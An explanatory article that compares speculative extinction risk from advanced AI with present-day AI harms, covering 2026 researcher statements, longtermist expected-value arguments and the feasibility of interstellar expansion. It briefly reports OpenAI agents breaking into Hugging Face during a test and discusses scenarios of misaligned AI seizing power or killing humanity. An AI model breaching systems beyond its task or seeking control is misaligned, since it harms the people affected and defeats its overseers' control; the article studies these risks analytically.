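# Extinction risk from advanced AI and present-day AI harms: how speculative and concrete threats are compared

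## What are the two kinds of AI risk being compared?

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern either extinction risk or present-day harm. Extinction risk from AI is the risk that systems far more capable than today's will cause the death of every human being. Present-day harm is harm that AI systems already in use are doing to people. Governments, companies and researchers have limited money and attention to divide between the two, and they disagree about how to weigh the possible death of everyone against smaller harms that have already happened. People who put present-day harm first often call extinction risk "speculative", but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

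The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the most capable people. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he added that those who build the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

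That last sentence is testimony about what his colleagues believe, not about whether they are right. Coxon's charge was also narrower than it sounded. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

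Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He also estimated the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up, he wrote that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

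After Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded on 10 September. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that neither Cooper nor anyone else needs to worry about that scenario. He argued that AI is already doing harm, that many of its risks are real, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse. He granted that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. In an earlier reaction, Marcus had called Coxon's picture of how people inside the two companies think "plausible". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes that reaction but treats it as a concession that the danger itself is not implausible.

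On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bill Gates, and the philosophers Peter Singer, Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how AI would cause extinction, which probably made it easier for such a mixed group to sign.

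Marcus did not sign it, although two months earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why anyone who really believed in the risk would work on the technology. One answer, from Coxon's posts, is that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build it first. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, rejected the idea that people must choose between the two kinds of risk. He listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent too, and said societies can manage several risks at once.

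### The basic terms

Extinction, in the strict sense, means that no one survives. A pandemic that killed 99 per cent of the roughly eight billion people now alive would not be extinction, because about 80 million would survive.

Existential risk covers extinction as well as any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case that need not kill anyone, in which a superintelligent AI brings about a future that people thought they wanted, and it turns out that "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". The quotation appears in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*.

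Speakers and reporters use "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" interchangeably, which affects the probabilities they give. Hubinger's estimate was for the death of all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a broader category whose probability must be equal or higher. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz ask how scientists rate the risk of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life, and answer with a figure from Toby Ord of Oxford University of one in 30 over a century. But Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe, and a pandemic could kill most people without being one if the survivors rebuilt.

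*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, gives an example of present-day harm. It says that at the start of the Iran war the United States bombed a primary school, killing as many as 180 people, after the military had relied on AI to identify it as a target. Near-term risk is risk from existing AI systems or modest extensions of them, whether or not the harm has occurred. One example is the risk Amodei warned of in September 2026, when he said that within months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet and do billions of dollars of damage.

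Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing the goal of a test that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. (The Los Angeles Times column puts the blame on OpenAI's staff, who had switched off safeguards. That is compatible with calling the behaviour misaligned.)

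Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the main one. A strong longtermist might fund a small reduction in extinction risk ahead of a programme that would save more lives this year, for the sake of everyone who could live later.

Two terms come from the theory of probability and decision. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence: it records how strongly he believes something, and no count of past cases stands behind it. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed:

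$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 800 million lives, counting only the eight billion people now alive. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is still 800,000 lives. A small probability of losing everyone can therefore outweigh a large harm that is certain, so much of the dispute is about whether anyone can justify the probability used in the calculation.

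### Near in time, but not demonstrated

A threat is concrete if someone has observed or demonstrated both its mechanism and the resulting harm. It is speculative if at least one essential step has yet to be observed or demonstrated. These definitions don't depend on timing, so classifying present-day harm or extinction as concrete or speculative is separate from judging how near it is.

"Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He thinks the worst that current models can do is hack into things and damage infrastructure. Yet he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Hubinger's ten years and Marks's "next few years" are also well within most readers' lifetimes. By these estimates the threat is close in time,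 but it depends on systems that do not exist. It therefore falls outside near-term risk as defined above, unless the step from today's models to superintelligence turns out to be modest. The size of that step is part of what the two sides dispute.

An asteroid impact large enough to endanger humanity, by contrast, has a well-established mechanism, but almost nobody expects to see one. The physics is well understood, and the fossil record preserves the effects of at least one enormous collision. Broad and Metz report that NASA puts the risk of such an impact this century at essentially zero.

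Present-day harms can be real but poorly measured. The Los Angeles Times column lists job losses and environmental damage from data centres as harms of the AI industry but gives no figure for either. Even the deaths at the bombed school are hard to count as an AI harm, because how far AI caused them depends on whether officers working without the tool would have chosen the same target. The columnist himself insists that humans, not AI, bombed the school.

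### Three meanings of "speculative"

Marcus mainly objects that no one has adequately explained how AI would cause extinction. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over the world, and even if no one could unplug them, he writes, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every last person. He has never seen anyone from the camp that warns of extinction do so with sophistication. Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar point in the Los Angeles Times column. He calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all involve untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. Coxon has conceded part of this, writing on X that he needs to work on explaining how AI would end humanity and that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. This leaves critics with little to check, though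 it does not prove that AI could not end humanity.

Other critics object to assigning a probability at all, even if someone could fully describe the mechanism. Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" and says that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Talking Points Memo likewise complains of people putting probabilities on things they have no framework for. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", which added an eminent person's judgement but no method. Surveys and forecasting tournaments gather such judgements more systematically, but they also have no past human extinctions to count. Critics who make this objection sometimes overlook that if nobody can know the probability, nobody can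 know that it is negligible. Big Technology accepts this, saying that dismissing the fears completely would be unwise.

Amodei objects to the single number for a different reason. In an interview reported in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he said that "10%" sounds like a roll of the dice, when the danger depends on which path the industry takes. In a hypothetical case where the chance of catastrophe is 1% if companies coordinate and 19% if they race, and the two paths are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10%. The total would also be 10% if the chance were 10% on both paths, so someone who hears only the total cannot tell whether coordination would reduce the risk.

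"Speculative" can also describe the stakes, meaning how much would be lost if the threat came true, as distinct from how likely it is. The death of everyone now alive would be a loss of about eight billion lives. Longtermists usually add the people who would otherwise have been born later, and some add populations living around other stars. Those larger totals depend on an imagined future and technologies nobody has built. A critic can agree that AI might well kill everyone and still call these totals speculative.

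### One example: an engineered pandemic

Suppose that somebody uses an AI system to help design a pathogen, releases it, and every human being dies.

The early steps of the mechanism have some support. According to Gulf News, a 2025 RAND report found that progress in AI "has the potential to transform the design of synthetic pathogens". The report outlined an attack in which people create new pathogens in a laboratory, deliver them to chosen places and infect large populations. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for Claude's help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. This is weak evidence because a blocked request is far from a weapon, and the company noted that such research can also help develop vaccines and treatments.

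The last step, from very many deaths to no survivors, has no such support. Broad and Metz write that a gallon of anthrax could end human life if "suitably distributed", but distribution is nearly all of the difficulty, because anthrax does not spread readily from person to person and an attacker would have to bring it to everyone. RAND's researchers concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. They also pictured humans carrying out the attack. An AI system carrying it out alone would be a further step that nobody has observed.

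Ord's one in 30 covers existential catastrophe from pandemics with or without help from AI, so it isn't the probability of this scenario. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the New York Times that he worries far more about a virus escaping a laboratory than about an AI escaping one, but he was comparing events that kill millions rather than everyone. An estimate for this scenario would need the chance that someone tries, the chance that AI makes the difference between failure and success, and the chance that nobody survives. Records of past attacks and outbreaks might help a little with the first two, but there are no past cases to help with the third.

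The number of lives at stake is the least speculative part of extinction risk if only people alive today are counted, because the world's population is known to within a few per cent. Estimates that include later generations on Earth depend on an assumption about how long humanity would have lasted without an AI attack, and those that add settlements around other stars also assume that people or their machines would have reached them.

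## Why do longtermists give human extinction so much weight?

Longtermists think a life a thousand years from now matters as much as a life today. They also think that the future could hold an enormous number of lives, that extinction would permanently prevent all of them, and that people alive now can make extinction less likely. If they are right on every point, even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than nearly anything else a government or donor could fund.

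### The steps of the argument

Almost everyone accepts that it would be wrong to bury nuclear waste where it will poison somebody in 500 years, even though the victim does not exist yet. The longtermist argument about extinction needs the stronger claim that it is a loss if future people never exist. Extinction would leave nobody to suffer or miss anything, and many people who agree about the waste reject the stronger claim.

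Longtermists also refuse to discount future welfare just because it is in the future. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They report that almost all moral philosophers agree the rate should be zero. Economists are more divided, and in a survey the paper cites, 38 per cent of specialists agreed.

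To estimate how many people there could be, longtermists begin with a humanity that never leaves Earth. If it lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with ten billion lives per century, there will be $10^{14}$, or 100 trillion, future lives. Settling the Solar System raises the figure to $10^{27}$, and settling the Milky Way raises it to $10^{36}$, or $10^{45}$ if conscious minds can run on computers. The expected number can be large even if none of these futures is likely. A 50 per cent credence that there will be no future people only halves it, while a 1 per cent credence in a trillion lives per century for 100 million years makes it 100 times the Earth-bound figure.

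Extinction is permanent, whereas the survivors of a near-extinction could in principle rebuild. Many people do not at first see much moral difference between the two. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

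Permanence also matters to how fast technology should advance. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety before speed, even though delay also means fewer lives. He supposed that ten billion people could live around each of the $10^{13}$ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. That would be $10^{23}$ people at any one time, so more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement is delayed. But galaxies last for billions of years, so he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

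Longtermists must also show that people can reduce the risk. Their best-documented case is the search for asteroids. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996, and by 2012 it had tracked over 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, at a cost of $71 million. Tracking an asteroid does not deflect it, but it provides the warning needed to try. There is no comparable record for AI, and Greaves and MacAskill rely on their own judgement of what money could achieve. Their argument also requires the benefit to last, though later dangers could erode it.

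### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

Suppose a project reduces the probability of extinction by one in a million. The table gives the project's expected value in lives for three populations.

| Population | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | $8 \times 10^{9}$ | 8,000 |
| Bostrom's Earth-bound future | $10^{16}$ | 10 billion |
| Bostrom's settled universe | $10^{52}$ | $10^{46}$ |

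The two future populations come from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). For Earth, he assumed at least a billion people alive at any time for another billion years, which gives $10^{16}$ lives of about a century each. His largest figure requires people or machines to settle other stars, if that is possible at all, and to run human minds on computers there.

The project is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the population. Even if a sceptic gives the largest figure only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, the project would still save $10^{34}$ expected lives, far more than if humanity were certain to stay on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest future to which a person gives any credence tends to determine the total.

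Bostrom made an arithmetic error in his paper when estimating the value of reducing existential risk. He gave the figure of $10^{52}$ lives a 1 per cent chance of being correct, then wrote that cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or $10^{20}$ lives. A reader who tried to repeat the calculation asked for help in an online forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Bostrom's inputs actually give $10^{50} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}$ lives, ten billion times his answer. The error understates his case, so his conclusion still holds, but if an error that large makes no difference, the calculation can hardly help anyone choose between real projects.

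Greaves and MacAskill share the worry that tiny credences in highly speculative futures might determine the whole result, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. They therefore repeat their calculations counting only the $10^{14}$ lives of their Earth-bound future. Their benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. With the smaller population, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02 lives, and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003. Spending $100 on AI safety does the equivalent of saving 100 lives, still far more than bednets.

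That last figure depends on two guesses. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 per cent of such catastrophes. If both numbers were 0.001 per cent, $100 would buy only 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call that combination unreasonable but concede that this is contentious. If the calculation leaves out space settlement, the result depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much spending can reduce that risk, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates.

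### Why AI heads many longtermists' lists

In *The Precipice* (March 2020), Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put the risk from misaligned AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30, from nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and from asteroids at one in a million. The AI figure is the product of a 50 per cent chance that somebody builds human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that such AI leads to existential catastrophe.

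Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he says they should only give the right order of magnitude. He also described the case for existential risk from AI as "clearly speculative", as an interviewer reminded him in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*. He finished the book before ChatGPT existed, so his one in ten estimate was not an assessment of current systems. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, updated his views on some other risks, judging that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had increased.

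Permanence helps explain why longtermists rank AI above nuclear war. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at only about 0.1 per cent, because he expected the survivors of most such wars to recover eventually. A government trying to save as many lives as possible in the coming decades would give nuclear war a high priority. Shulman and Thornley point out that a strong longtermist with the same budget would probably move some of that money to AI and pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill expected extra money for AI risk to achieve a lot because few people were working on it when they wrote. In 2021 only one major foundation made it a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year.

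### A case that needs no future people

Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. An agency estimates what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death and converts that amount into the "value of a statistical life". If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to reduce their risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for this value is about $7 million.

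In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Toby Ord's figures of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, they derive a 17 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

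Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American programme that would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after they discount it at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if the government ignored foreigners and everyone born later.

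The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans would be worth less than the programme's $400 billion cost. They also treat Ord's estimate of AI risk as the chance of five billion deaths, although his estimate would also count scenarios in which an AI permanently seized power but left people alive.

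The case for spending on AI is more robust than the case for the whole programme, because AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion, while most of the programme's money would go on defences against pandemics. On the same assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about one in 50,000.

The same method would not justify everything a strong longtermist might want, such as deep cuts to pensions and medical care for a minute reduction in extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage, since they think voters would reject a government that made such cuts. The method also would not justify funding many refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, because refuges would save few of the people now alive. Governments could build them only as far as citizens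 were willing to pay for humanity's survival as a moral cause. If each American contributed $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

Cost-benefit analysis of this kind also gives extinction no special status. The deaths of eight billion people count for 1.6 times as much as the deaths of five billion. A government that followed this analysis would also fund protection against present-day harms wherever the benefits exceeded the costs.

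### Ethical objections

On a person-affecting view of ethics, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction does not harm people who never exist, on this view, so it is bad mainly because of what it does to people alive at the time. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that if humanity suddenly went extinct, the roughly six billion people then alive would lose an average of about 40 years of life each. He considered that loss similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, and wrote that preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

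He then tried to restore the larger stakes by arguing that there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will live long enough to enjoy the benefits of space settlement. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want rapid technological progress as well as safety, since they benefit only if that future arrives before they die. But this would require both radical life extension and interstellar expansion, and nobody has achieved either. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis makes the more modest point that extinction might harm existing people in ways that a count of lost years leaves out.

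Greaves and MacAskill respond that an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty. A misaligned superintelligence, or a dictator who controlled one, could rule a large population for as long as civilisation lasts. Making those lives better would be good even if creating extra people is not. This argument may justify keeping AI safety as a longtermist priority, but it applies to a danger other than extinction. They also accept that the population might consist almost entirely of AIs, in which case the argument depends on AIs being able to have good or bad lives.

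Some philosophers refuse to compare futures that contain different people. Any large policy changes who meets whom and which children they have, so on this view nobody can say that one policy's distant future is better than another's. Greaves and MacAskill object that this would undermine the duty to fight climate change, because most of its expected damage will fall on people who do not yet exist. Their objection gives a good reason to care about whoever will live in the future, but it does not establish that an empty future would be a loss.

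A separate objection concerns what we owe to people whom AI is harming now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high and the best option neither breaks a serious moral prohibition nor demands an extreme sacrifice. One of their examples is a Briton in the Second World War, who might have a duty to fight even though doing so would make only a tiny difference to any other individual. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. The comparison may therefore fail for a donor who could help known victims of present-day harm.

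Their reply also concerns people deciding where to donate or which career to pursue. By contrast, a company whose AI system has wrongly caused someone to lose a job owes that person a remedy because it caused the harm, and it cannot fulfill that duty by funding research on superintelligence. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some prohibitions may hold however great the long-term benefit, and expect that people can almost always pursue that benefit without violating them. A strong longtermist can therefore accept strict duties to people whom AI has harmed and still give any remaining money to preventing extinction.

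## Which AI threats depend on interstellar expansion, and is it feasible?

Interstellar expansion, the settlement of other star systems by people or machines from Earth, plays three roles in arguments about AI. It increases the number of future lives at stake, as in Bostrom's largest population estimate. It is also something an AI might do after taking over the Earth. Finally, it could create new threats if a disaster in one distant settlement spread to all the others.

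Killing everyone on Earth does not require interstellar expansion. An engineered pandemic would take place entirely on Earth, and the only people living elsewhere are a few astronauts who depend on Earth for supplies. If anything, the lack of settlements elsewhere makes extinction easier, because an attacker has only one planet to target. Critics who dismiss extinction risk because starships are science fiction are mistaken, since the feasibility of interstellar travel affects how much would be lost in an extinction but not how likely one is.

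Settling other star systems might protect people from some dangers. A commenter in the online discussion *Interstellar civilization operating on technology indistinguishable from magic* wrote that nuclear weapons pose no threat across star systems unless somebody accelerates them to near the speed of light, and that colonists might evolve to be too different for one virus to target them all. The commenter did not think it especially speculative that an AI would destroy people after they acquire interstellar capabilities. But that scenario has an extra undemonstrated step, since somebody has to develop interstellar travel as well as the AI.

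In 2014, the science fiction author Charles Stross told Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that he thought settlement could spread through space at close to the speed of light with advanced AI or mind uploading (running a human mind on a computer). Stross was not discussing a hostile AI, but one that had seized the Earth could attempt the same expansion without having to keep passengers alive. Expansion beyond the Solar System would not affect the people the AI had already killed, but it would matter to anyone living elsewhere and to a longtermist comparing possible futures.

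### Beckstead's review

Beckstead talked to Stross for a review of whether people will ever be able to settle other stars. Some of Beckstead's correspondents had resisted longtermist arguments by denying that such settlement had a reasonable chance of happening. Beckstead did not believe the arguments essentially depended on space settlement, but he thought the evidence for its feasibility was strong and wanted to test that view.

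Beckstead spent 36 hours on the project. He searched for books, papers and articles on both sides, and interviewed Stross, the NASA scientist Geoffrey Landis, the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin and his own colleague Anders Sandberg. He chose Stross because others had recommended him as a well-informed pessimist, and because he had seen no better sceptical arguments than those in Stross's essay. Beckstead assumed unlimited time and no major catastrophe, and asked whether settlements could eventually survive without help from Earth. Somebody would have to try, load a ship with everything a civilisation needs, accelerate it, keep enough of the cargo intact, slow down at the other end and build the civilisation there.

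The best-informed people generally believed that interstellar expansion would eventually be possible, and Beckstead found no book or academic paper arguing that it was impossible. Enthusiasts are more likely than sceptics to write books about starships, which weakens this evidence. One of Beckstead's replies to this problem was that NASA researchers would probably know of any good objection. But Landis had told him that most people at NASA had not thought deeply about the question, so the lack of objections from them is little evidence that none exist. A 285-page report by the US National Research Council gave the subject two pages and concluded that nobody can yet say whether settlements beyond Earth could outlast human presence on Earth.

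Some popular objections to interstellar travel turned out to be poor. Several journalists had argued that weightlessness makes long voyages impossible, without considering that a rotating ship would produce artificial gravity. The science writer Ed Regis had compared hitting a grain of salt at high speed to hitting a hydrogen bomb. Beckstead calculated that hitting a one-milligram grain at 10 per cent of the speed of light would release about as much energy as 100 kilograms of TNT, a serious impact but one that armour could perhaps withstand.

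Distance is a harder problem. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, and the Voyager 1 probe would need more than 70,000 years to travel that far at its present speed of 17 kilometres per second. The version of the review published by the Global Priorities Project quotes Stross's estimate of the energy needed to send a two-tonne capsule there in about 42 years. Accelerating and stopping it would take roughly $2 \times 10^{18}$ joules, or about five days of the world's electricity production in 2007. Stross deliberately left out the fuel the capsule would have to carry and assumed that no energy was wasted, so a real mission would need far more.

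Stross's main objections concerned what happens after arrival. He thought that today's industrial civilisation probably requires at least a billion people to run its factories, schools, laboratories and hospitals, and he found it extremely hard to see how a colony could replace it with fewer than hundreds of thousands. He also could not see who would pay, since the investment might take centuries to earn anything back. Beckstead agreed that building a civilisation at the destination was the most uncertain step.

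Beckstead answered that advanced robots could do the building, which he described as an intuition. Stross also saw no insurmountable obstacle if advanced AI or mind uploading became available, but he considered it unsettled whether either is possible even in principle. He was highly sceptical of interstellar expansion without them.

If Stross is right, interstellar expansion requires advanced AI, but such AI could be dangerous even if humanity never left the solar system. Anyone who doubts that such AI is possible therefore has reason to doubt both the threat and the enormous future populations. It is harder to accept the AI but dismiss expansion as fantasy, because a machine that could defeat humanity might also be able to do much of the engineering that Stross thought people could not.

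### A plan to reach other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how humanity could send machines to every galaxy within reach. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise elsewhere. They asked what future engineers could plausibly build within the known laws of physics, and assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task.

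**Energy capture.** Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw material into orbit, where factories turn it into mirrors and generators that send more energy back to the mines. Each batch of collectors speeds up the next, and after 31 years the machines have taken Mercury apart completely and built a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun.

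The physics of this step is well established. The Sun emits $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, so in about 80 minutes it releases enough energy to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than mirrors need to be. But nobody has mined another planet or built a mine that can build more mines.

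An AI that dismantled a planet to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could kill everyone without leaving the Solar System. A swarm that captured nearly all of the Sun's light would leave the Earth dark and frozen unless its builders left a gap. But an AI able to dismantle a planet would presumably have quicker ways to kill people.

**Self-replicating probes.** Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever else the settlement required. Armstrong and Sandberg compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large structure using sunlight and material from its surroundings. This shows that small self-replicators are physically possible, but an acorn grows in soil and air, and no engineer has built a machine that can reproduce itself from bare rock in a vacuum. The paper's upper limit for the machine's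 mass is 500 tonnes, the mass of the self-copying part of a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

**Launch.** A fixed launcher would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only for stopping. The launcher could be a coilgun, which pulls an object along with a row of electromagnets. The physics of electromagnetic launch is established, but the plan's slowest probes would leave at half the speed of light. Voyager 1 travels at less than 0.006 per cent of the speed of light.

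Dust is a serious danger at such speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe could survive a blast equal to a grenade, and calculated that at 99 per cent of the speed of light, about 31 probes would have to be launched towards each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive. They rounded this up to 40. The number rises exponentially with the density of the dust, so with ten times as many dangerous particles, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

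**Deceleration.** The probe has to stop itself, because nobody is waiting at the destination with a machine to catch it. The change in speed that a rocket can achieve is

$$\Delta v = c \tanh\left(\frac{I}{c}\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $m_0$ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, $m_1$ is the mass left at the end, and $I$ measures how much push the fuel gives for its mass. For nuclear fission, Armstrong and Sandberg put $I/c$ at about 0.04. Stopping from half the speed of light then requires a rocket about a million times heavier than its payload, or 31 tonnes for a 30-gram machine.

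The table gives their results for three kinds of rocket, with masses rounded up. The last column shows how long a completed Dyson swarm would take to supply the energy for all the launches.

| Rocket used for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
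| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The "six hours" of the title therefore includes neither the decades spent building the swarm nor the journeys, many of which would last billions of years. With 500-tonne payloads, the fusion launches would use the swarm's entire output for 11,400 years.

Reactors use fission every day, but nobody has built a fission rocket like the one in the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that it would extract 90 per cent of the theoretically available energy, and cited a source for the claim that current reactor designs could exceed 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, their equation gives a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31. They acknowledged that rocket efficiency and dust were the most vulnerable parts of the design. But they did not rely on methods that might make stopping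 much easier, such as a magnetic sail that brakes against the destination galaxy's magnetic field.

The plan to reach other galaxies is far more ambitious than anything needed to reach nearby stars, and its failure would not confine humanity to the Solar System. But settling the Milky Way is also difficult. Dust is much denser inside a galaxy, and Armstrong and Sandberg conceded that their fastest probes might have to start from staging posts outside the galaxy.

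The Fermi paradox is some evidence against Armstrong and Sandberg's view that expansion is feasible. By their figures, civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Perhaps there were no such civilisations, or they are hiding, or expansion is much harder than the plan implies. Armstrong and Sandberg considered the last possibility but saw no theoretical reason why expansion would be so hard that every species that tried it would fail. Landis took the possibility more seriously and told Beckstead that the lack of any sign of aliens might mean there are obstacles nobody has thought of.

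### Would many settlements make disaster inevitable?

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that very wide space settlement would make humanity less safe. People who favour settlement often say it would make humanity safer, because no single war or asteroid could kill everyone. Stone is concerned with disasters that spread from one star system to all the others, such as a swarm of armed, self-replicating machines. Another example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a small region of space drops to a lower-energy state and a bubble of destruction expands from it at the speed of light.

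Each additional settlement is another place where somebody could start such a disaster, by accident or on purpose. If each of $N$ settlements independently has a probability $p$ of doing so in any century, the chance of at least one disaster in $T$ centuries is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{NT}$$

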